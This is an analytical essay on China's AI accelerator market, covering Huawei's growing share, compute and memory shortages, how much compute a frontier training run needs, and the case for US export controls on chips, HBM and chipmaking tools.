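Suppose a country imports 70 units of compute a year and produces 30, so domestic firms have 30% of the market. Imports then stop, and domestic firms raise their output by half, to 45 units. Their share rises to 100%, but total supply falls from 100 units to 45. To make up for the lost imports, they would have had to more than triple their output.

This follows from the definition of share:

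total supply = domestic output ÷ domestic share

Supply grows only if output grows by a larger factor than share. In the example, output grew 1.5-fold and share grew 3.3-fold, so supply fell to 1.5 ÷ 3.3, or 45% of its earlier level.

The number of AI accelerators sold in China grew by about 5% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, even though Nvidia's share fell from 64% to 34%. The total was 2 million in the first half of 2026, and IDC's growth rates for different kinds of accelerator, reported in Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), imply about 1.9 million a year earlier. Nvidia's shipments fell by 530,000, while other suppliers added some 640,000. IDC expects growth of 19% for the whole of 2026.

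Whether the compute grew depends on which devices disappeared. If they were all H20s, at 0.15 H100e each, China lost 80,000 H100e. The new accelerators needed to average only 0.13 H100e to replace that, and a 950PR provides 0.46. But each H20 also has 4 TB a second of memory bandwidth. To replace that, the new accelerators would need to average more than 3.3 TB a second, which is slightly more than a 910C has and twice what a 950PR has. So China probably gained arithmetic capacity but lost some memory bandwidth, which matters more than arithmetic for generating text. If many of the missing devices were stronger than H20s, China may have lost both.

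The thought experiment is closer to reality when the total includes rented compute. In October 2026, ServerNews reported a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China's available compute would grow from 4.6 million H100e to 8.8 million in 2027. About 65% of it would come from American-designed chips, and 2.8 million H100e would be rented abroad.

That leaves about 3.1 million H100e of domestic compute, or 35% of the total. If the US rule of November 19 ended all the rentals, and these had used only American-designed chips, the domestic share would rise to 51% with no additional Chinese accelerators, and total compute would fall by 32%. Few people expect the rule to work that completely, but a partial cut would also raise the domestic share and reduce total compute.

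A firm's or country's share can also look large or small depending on which market it is measured against. DIGITIMES forecasts that Chinese firms will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, with Huawei taking more than half of the Chinese market. Those shipments would give all Chinese firms combined about 13% of the world market, and an even smaller share of the world's compute.

### What market share does show

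Market share is useful for describing competition between suppliers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* converts market shares into an index of how well the United States and its partners could compete with China in everything from raw materials to applications. It treats computing capacity separately and finds that export controls keep China's total well below the American industry's.

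Revenue share is a guide to how much designers can reinvest. Developing an accelerator and its software costs about the same whether the company sells 50,000 chips or 500,000, so sales that move from Nvidia to a Chinese designer help pay for that designer's next generation. Cambricon made its first annual net profit in 2025, after its revenue began to grow rapidly. But revenue can also rise because of higher prices, as with Huawei's 950PR, which give the designer more money to reinvest without supplying customers with any more compute.

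Share also affects which hardware developers write software for, and each model released with software optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips makes them more useful to later customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's CANN platform is now thought to have more than four million developers. In April 2026, DeepSeek released its V4 model with software optimised for Ascend. It had given Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to the model. Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud services offered V4 within hours of its release.

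Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia accelerators and used Huawei's to run it. A single market share figure doesn't show this split, because it adds together accelerators bought for training and for inference. A developer that uses Huawei's accelerators only for inference has solved part of the software problem, but it still depends on Nvidia to train its next model.

Bargaining power depends on market share and on what each side can do without the other. Huawei can raise prices and ask buyers to supply their own HBM because buyers have few alternatives. Alibaba has more bargaining power than most because it can use T-Head's accelerators. Access to Nvidia chips also gives buyers leverage, even if they buy few, as long as Huawei believes they could buy more. Buyers are losing some of this leverage. In December 2026, 凤凰网 cited reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance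 were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic suppliers because of tighter US controls.

### When one supplier has half the market

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, two equal firms score 5,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000.

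China's accelerator market had a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 3,500 in 2025, based on IDC's unit shares, when Nvidia had 55% of the market. The index was a little over 2,000 in the first half of 2026, because Huawei's share had grown and Nvidia's had shrunk. Concentration would rise again if Nvidia left, because Huawei shipped 49% of all Chinese-designed accelerators in 2025, which gives the Chinese suppliers on their own an HHI of about 2,800. Bernstein's projected shares for 2026 give an HHI of at least 2,700 for the whole market.

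The index probably understates Huawei's market power during a shortage. Normally, customers who dislike the leading supplier's terms can go to a rival, which then produces more. Cambricon and the other designers can't easily produce more, because Huawei has priority for the wafers and Chinese HBM they would need. Even so, nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier.

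The main danger for small developers is how the leading supplier rations its output. Suppose Chinese firms make 100 accelerators, half of them made by Huawei, while large internet companies want 100 and small developers want 50. The number small developers receive depends on how the suppliers ration, even if total supply and market shares stay the same. If every buyer gets the same proportion of its order, small developers receive 33. If Huawei sells all of its 50 to the large companies and its rivals split theirs in proportion to the remaining demand, small developers receive 25. If the rivals also favour large customers, small developers receive none.

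Huawei has reasons to serve large customers first. Its 2026 revenue forecast depends on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and a large customer's engineers can help fix its software. Huawei also needs accelerators for its own cloud service and Pangu models, so it competes with some of the developers it supplies.

Small developers can rent accelerators from cloud companies, and many would do so even without a shortage because they can't afford a cluster. But cloud companies also train their own models, and when accelerators are scarce, they may keep more of them or charge higher rents. A developer that has adapted its software to CANN would also have to redo much of that work to move to Cambricon or T-Head.

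If 11 Chinese suppliers had similar market shares, model developers would have to support many incompatible platforms or choose one with few users. Because Huawei is dominant, they have one main platform to support, and every improvement to CANN reaches half the market. Small developers benefit most, provided they can get the accelerators, because they have the fewest engineers to spare for moving code.

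## Does supply limit Chinese developers, and do export controls tighten the limit?

Chinese companies together had access to about 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025. The American developer OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind was using 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million.

People draw different conclusions from this gap. Some argue that scarcity is holding Chinese developers back and that the United States should keep its export controls. Others reply that China already has enough compute to train a leading model. Critics, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that the controls give Huawei a captive market and so help Chinese suppliers grow.

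### The scarcity argument

McGuire made the case for scarcity in December 2025, when the United States was about to allow sales of the H200. It needs three premises:

1. Chinese firms make little compute. Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's.
2. Foreign supply can't fill the gap. Nvidia has stopped its licensed sales, and the November rule threatens rented capacity.
3. Developing leading models takes more compute than these sources provide.

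McGuire adds that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so controls can preserve an American lead only through compute.

The third premise is the hardest to establish because it concerns what developers need, not how many chips exist. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek, which has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint. By McGuire's account, it did so most recently in the paper for its V3.2 model. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of all the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and they would cost about $6 billion at Huawei's current price.

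DeepSeek would buy more AI chips from Huawei if Huawei could make them, according to *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's reporting. Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to need more than a year to fill DeepSeek's planned order, because memory is scarce and other customers are waiting.

The slow delivery alone is weak evidence of a supply limit. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that the site could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, so DeepSeek couldn't use all the accelerators much sooner. The size of the site is stronger evidence, because the order would use less than a quarter of the planned gigawatt if each 950DT needs about as much power as an accelerator in CloudMatrix.

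Alibaba expects its cloud business to keep growing despite the shortage, but more slowly. In November 2026 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, lowered the business's growth forecast for the next financial year from 50% to between 30% and 45%, and said that the company might reduce its long-term target of 20 GW of data centres, according to 王 (2026), in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*. Wu blamed new export rules and an uncertain supply chain, as 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. If the business earns 100 this year, it would earn 130 to 145 next year instead of 150, a reduction of between 3% and 13%.

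Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* reports that Wu also said on the same call that domestic computing power was "developing faster than we expected". Both statements can be true if Chinese accelerators are arriving quickly but not quickly enough to replace the foreign ones Alibaba had counted on.

Other large Chinese technology firms are also buying what chips they can, and they rushed to order Ascend 950s after DeepSeek released V4 in April, according to Newswav's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips*. Some of the rush was because the 950 was the only Chinese accelerator that supported a more compressed number format. Alibaba's cloud service offered V4 at DeepSeek's own prices from the first day, so the shortage didn't delay that launch or raise the price for customers.

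There is weaker evidence that scarce hardware has delayed a model. DeepSeek's R2 is the best-known case, but its training run failed on Huawei Ascend chips that DeepSeek already had, and more of the same chips would not have fixed the software.

### Is it a shortage of chips or of money?

Almost every AI developer would like more compute, including those in the United States, where Nvidia can barely keep up with demand, according to McGuire. So DeepSeek's complaint doesn't by itself show that Chinese developers are worse off.

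McGuire replies that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, and that Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027, with Chinese investment largely stagnant. McGuire thinks the main reason is that Chinese companies can't get enough accelerators to fill large data centres.

Alibaba invested 50.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, 60% more than a year earlier, and Tencent invested 65.1 billion. But higher spending doesn't necessarily buy proportionally more compute. Alibaba attributed part of its increase to higher component prices and to ordinary processors for AI agents.

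Money also limits Alibaba. Its free cash flow was negative 34.5 billion yuan in the quarter, and it sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI. It expects investment to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive after that as the supply of T-Head accelerators grows. Even if Nvidia could sell freely, Alibaba might not buy every accelerator it wanted.

Still, accelerator prices favour McGuire's explanation. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT to nearly double what Epoch AI had assumed, and DeepSeek still wants more of the chips than Huawei can make. Huawei would have trouble raising prices if Chinese buyers mainly lacked money.

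### How many accelerators does a leading model need?

The scarcity argument often relies on the growth of training runs. McGuire writes that the compute used for a frontier run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a country whose supply grew slowly would soon be unable to train a leading model.

Anthropic's recent disclosures cast doubt on this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

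If a developer uses 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second for 90 days, the number of H100s it needs is

10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,500

Huawei's 2026 output of 880,000 H100e is 27 times what the run would need. The run would take about 41,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 107 of the more than 1,000 CloudMatrix systems Huawei has deployed. It could instead use about 59,000 of the newer 950DTs, roughly a fifth of the number Epoch AI expects in 2026.

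People argue from these figures that supply can't prevent a Chinese developer from training a frontier model. The conclusion follows if the 10²⁶ figure applies to the leading models and the developer can train as efficiently as Anthropic and put enough accelerators in one place.

The last condition looks achievable. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has trained a model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*. DeepSeek's planned cluster could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days at 40% utilisation. Alibaba is already training its next Qwen model on T-Head accelerators, whereas Chinese developers usually train on foreign hardware and use domestic hardware to run the finished model. Alibaba hasn't said how many accelerators the run uses, and the run may not produce a good model.

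The 10²⁶ figure is less certain. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" allows for the strongest Claude models to have used more compute. He considers 3 × 10²⁶ possible for Claude Fable 5, a leading model of 2026, and guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. The next table shows how the requirement changes with the size of the run and the utilisation.

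| Training run, lasting 90 days | H100s needed | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation | 32,500 | 4% |
| 10²⁶, with half in reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation | 81,000 | 9% |
| 10²⁶ at 15% utilisation | 87,000 | 10% |
| 3 × 10²⁶ at 40% | 98,000 | 11% |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ at 40% | 488,000 | 55% |

The lower utilisation rates are realistic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for pretraining on the H800 and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. Even at the lower rates, only the largest run in the table would use a large share of Huawei's output, and that run is a guess about a future model.

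Training efficiency is a bigger problem. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a developer without Anthropic's methods would need more operations to make an equally good model. Three times as many would take about 98,000 H100s. Developers find better methods largely by running experiments, which also take compute.

### Experiments and users

If a leading model took only 32,500 H100s for three months, Anthropic could have trained one with less than 3% of the compute it was using at the end of 2025. At $2 per H100-hour, the run would cost about $140 million. Yet Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Its total spending has grown about as fast as McGuire expected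 the individual runs to grow.

Experiments account for much of the difference. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The companies spent the rest on trial runs, synthetic training data and models they never released.

The same accelerators can run experiments when they aren't busy with the final run, so a developer with OpenAI's ratio doesn't need ten times as many as the final run uses. Using 32,500 H100s for 90 days is equivalent to using about 8,000 for a year. If the final run takes 22.6% of the year's research compute, the developer needs about 35,000 H100s in total, only slightly more than the final run needs. If it takes 9.6%, the developer needs about 83,000. Releasing several large models a year would require several times as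 many.

A follower might spend less on experiments by copying what works. It can read published research, hire people from leading companies, or train on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, and MiniMax devotes a larger share of its research budget to final runs than OpenAI does. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Epoch AI notes that leading developers can also copy from smaller ones, particularly those that publish their models. Three companies are too few to show how much copying saves.

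Serving users also takes a large share of compute. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. At Anthropic, less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If a Chinese company split its compute the same way as OpenAI and trained one 10²⁶-operation model a year, it would need roughly 70,000 to 170,000 H100e in total.

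Several Chinese companies could have enough compute to train and serve a leading model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A Chinese developer with the same share of China's 2.8 million H100e would have 280,000 to 420,000 H100e. It would have a sixth to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI for testing ideas and attracting users.

The same amount of compute can be less useful when it is split among many developers. A developer with 300,000 H100e can finish a 10²⁶-operation run in 10 days. If thirty developers have 10,000 each, each needs nearly ten months, and many will repeat one another's experiments. Chinese officials could concentrate the accelerators by favouring a few developers, but fewer companies would then be trying different approaches.

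Money may limit the smallest developers before hardware does. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025. One 10²⁶-operation training run at $2 per chip-hour would have used all of it.

DeepSeek's plans are consistent with both the scarcity argument and the one-model calculation. Its new cluster would be large enough to train a model of this size, and Huawei markets the 950DT for training, but DeepSeek intends to use all 160,000 chips to answer users and still relies on Nvidia for training. Supply therefore seems to limit how many people Chinese developers can serve, and how much they can experiment, more than their ability to train one strong model.

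### Do controls create a captive market?

Huang told CNBC in May 2026 that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei. He valued that market at $50 billion for the year, four times the AI chip revenue Huawei expects in 2026. Huang has also called the move to Huawei's chips a "horrible outcome" for America.

In the captive-market argument, Chinese customers would mostly buy Nvidia accelerators if they could, but export controls force them to buy Chinese ones. The extra customers then enable Chinese suppliers to produce more and better accelerators than they otherwise would.

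The first step is well supported, since developers still choose Nvidia for training when they can get it. The second is only partly true, because Beijing has also restricted imports of the H20 and H200. McGuire thinks China was holding out for better chips. If Beijing instead wants to protect Huawei, part of the captive market would exist even without American controls.

The third step depends on whether Chinese suppliers lacked customers. Demand isn't a term in the supply equation. SMIC is nearly full and Huawei already supplies everything it can make, so another customer for the 950DT lengthens the queue but doesn't increase the number of accelerators produced.

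Demand could raise the output of the 950PR sooner, because the chip probably needs no HBM and Huawei now has a commercial reason to move wafers to it from phones. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the preference for phones could "change quickly", but the first extra 950PRs would still appear about eight months after such a change.

Higher prices might also lead CXMT to make more HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as much memory as a wafer of HBM, so CXMT would prefer HBM only if it earned more than three times as much per gigabyte. The 950DT's price suggests that customers will pay far more than usual for fast memory. But that money goes to Huawei, so CXMT has more reason to make HBM only if Huawei pays it more. Even then, CXMT would need suitable machines and better yields.

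### Paying for factories and fixing software

Supporters of the captive-market argument can accept all this and still argue that the main effect comes later. If a shortage lets Huawei charge $37,000 for a 950DT instead of $20,000, selling 240,000 a year would bring in an extra $4 billion annually. That would cover more than half of Huawei's estimated spending on chipmaking equipment in 2024.

Huawei was already buying on this scale while Nvidia still had about two-thirds of China's AI chip market, which weakens that reply. Huawei's loss of access to TSMC in 2020, together with state support, explains the spending better. Chinese firms also can't buy EUV machines or the most precise DUV ones at any price, so extra revenue adds less capacity than it would for a foundry in Taiwan.

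Developers who must use Ascend help fix its software, and this effect doesn't depend on new factories. DeepSeek prepared V4 for Ascend and orders followed, which is good evidence that one developer's work can make the hardware more attractive to others.

However, Huawei would probably sell all its accelerators in 2026 even if Nvidia could sell in China too. The same number of Ascends would be in use, but with different owners. Controls improve Huawei's software to the extent that they push the most capable developers to work on CANN instead of using Nvidia. That effect is plausible and could be large, but nobody has measured it.

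The captive-market argument should get stronger as supply catches up with demand, perhaps around 2029 or later. Once Huawei has accelerators it can't sell, each Nvidia device sold in China may replace a Huawei one, and export controls will directly support Chinese production.

### Accelerators, memory and tools

McGuire recommends against selling H200s to China. In McGuire's example, Nvidia sells China 3 million of the chips in 2026. That would be more computing power than China could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally and each built one data centre, each data centre would be nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest in operation at the time. Sales on that scale could also let Chinese cloud companies compete abroad.

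Actual sales were probably about 100,000 H200s between August and October, or about 3% of McGuire's example. That is still enough chips for three 10²⁶-operation training runs at once.

Huang recommends selling accelerators so that Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's software. Huang and McGuire disagree partly because McGuire wants to limit China's total compute, while Huang wants to keep Nvidia's market and the developers who build on its platform. A sale can both increase China's compute and weaken Huawei.

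To argue that the sales limit China's compute, Huang's supporters would need to show that the sales reduce Chinese production by more than they add to China's supply. Sales of 3 million H200s would have to reduce production by more than 3 million H100e over the following years, which is more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. That seems unlikely while Huawei sells everything it makes, but it would be more plausible after 2029.

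Decisions about memory and tools depend even more on which input is scarce:

| Binding constraint | Selling accelerators | Selling HBM | Selling chipmaking tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Adds compute and replaces few Ascends | Lets Huawei finish more 950DTs | Tools for HBM raise output, while tools for logic mostly don't |
| Logic dies | Adds compute and replaces few Ascends | Adds little | Lithography machines and spare parts raise output |
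| Customers | Mostly replaces Chinese accelerators | Adds little | Adds little |
| Software | Adds compute that developers can use at once | Adds accelerators that developers struggle to use | Adds accelerators that developers struggle to use |

While memory is the limit, withholding HBM keeps about seven times as much compute out of China per dollar of lost sales as withholding H200s. At an 80% packaging yield, Huawei needs 120 GB of HBM to finish one 96 GB 950DT. That memory is worth $1,800 at Epoch AI's price of $15 per gigabyte, and withholding it keeps out about 0.5 H100e. Withholding an H200 worth about $25,000 keeps out 1 H100e. If logic dies became the limit, withholding the same memory would keep almost no compute out of China.

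Controls on lithography machines work more slowly. While memory limits production, blocking new machines would hardly change 950DT output. But dies could become the limit again by 2028, and a factory takes years to build. If a government waited for a die shortage before restricting the machines, many would already be installed. Controls on memory-stacking tools are more urgent, because CXMT needs those tools now to convert its lines.

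Someone who accepts the captive-market argument can therefore still support strict controls on HBM and tools. Selling accelerators to China would take customers from Huawei, and withholding memory and tools would limit what Huawei could build for its remaining customers. Restricting accelerators while allowing tool sales would help Chinese suppliers most, because it would give them customers and the means to expand. American and allied controls were fairly close to this for several years. They blocked Nvidia's best accelerators two years before they covered HBM, and they still allowed sales of many advanced tools in 2025.
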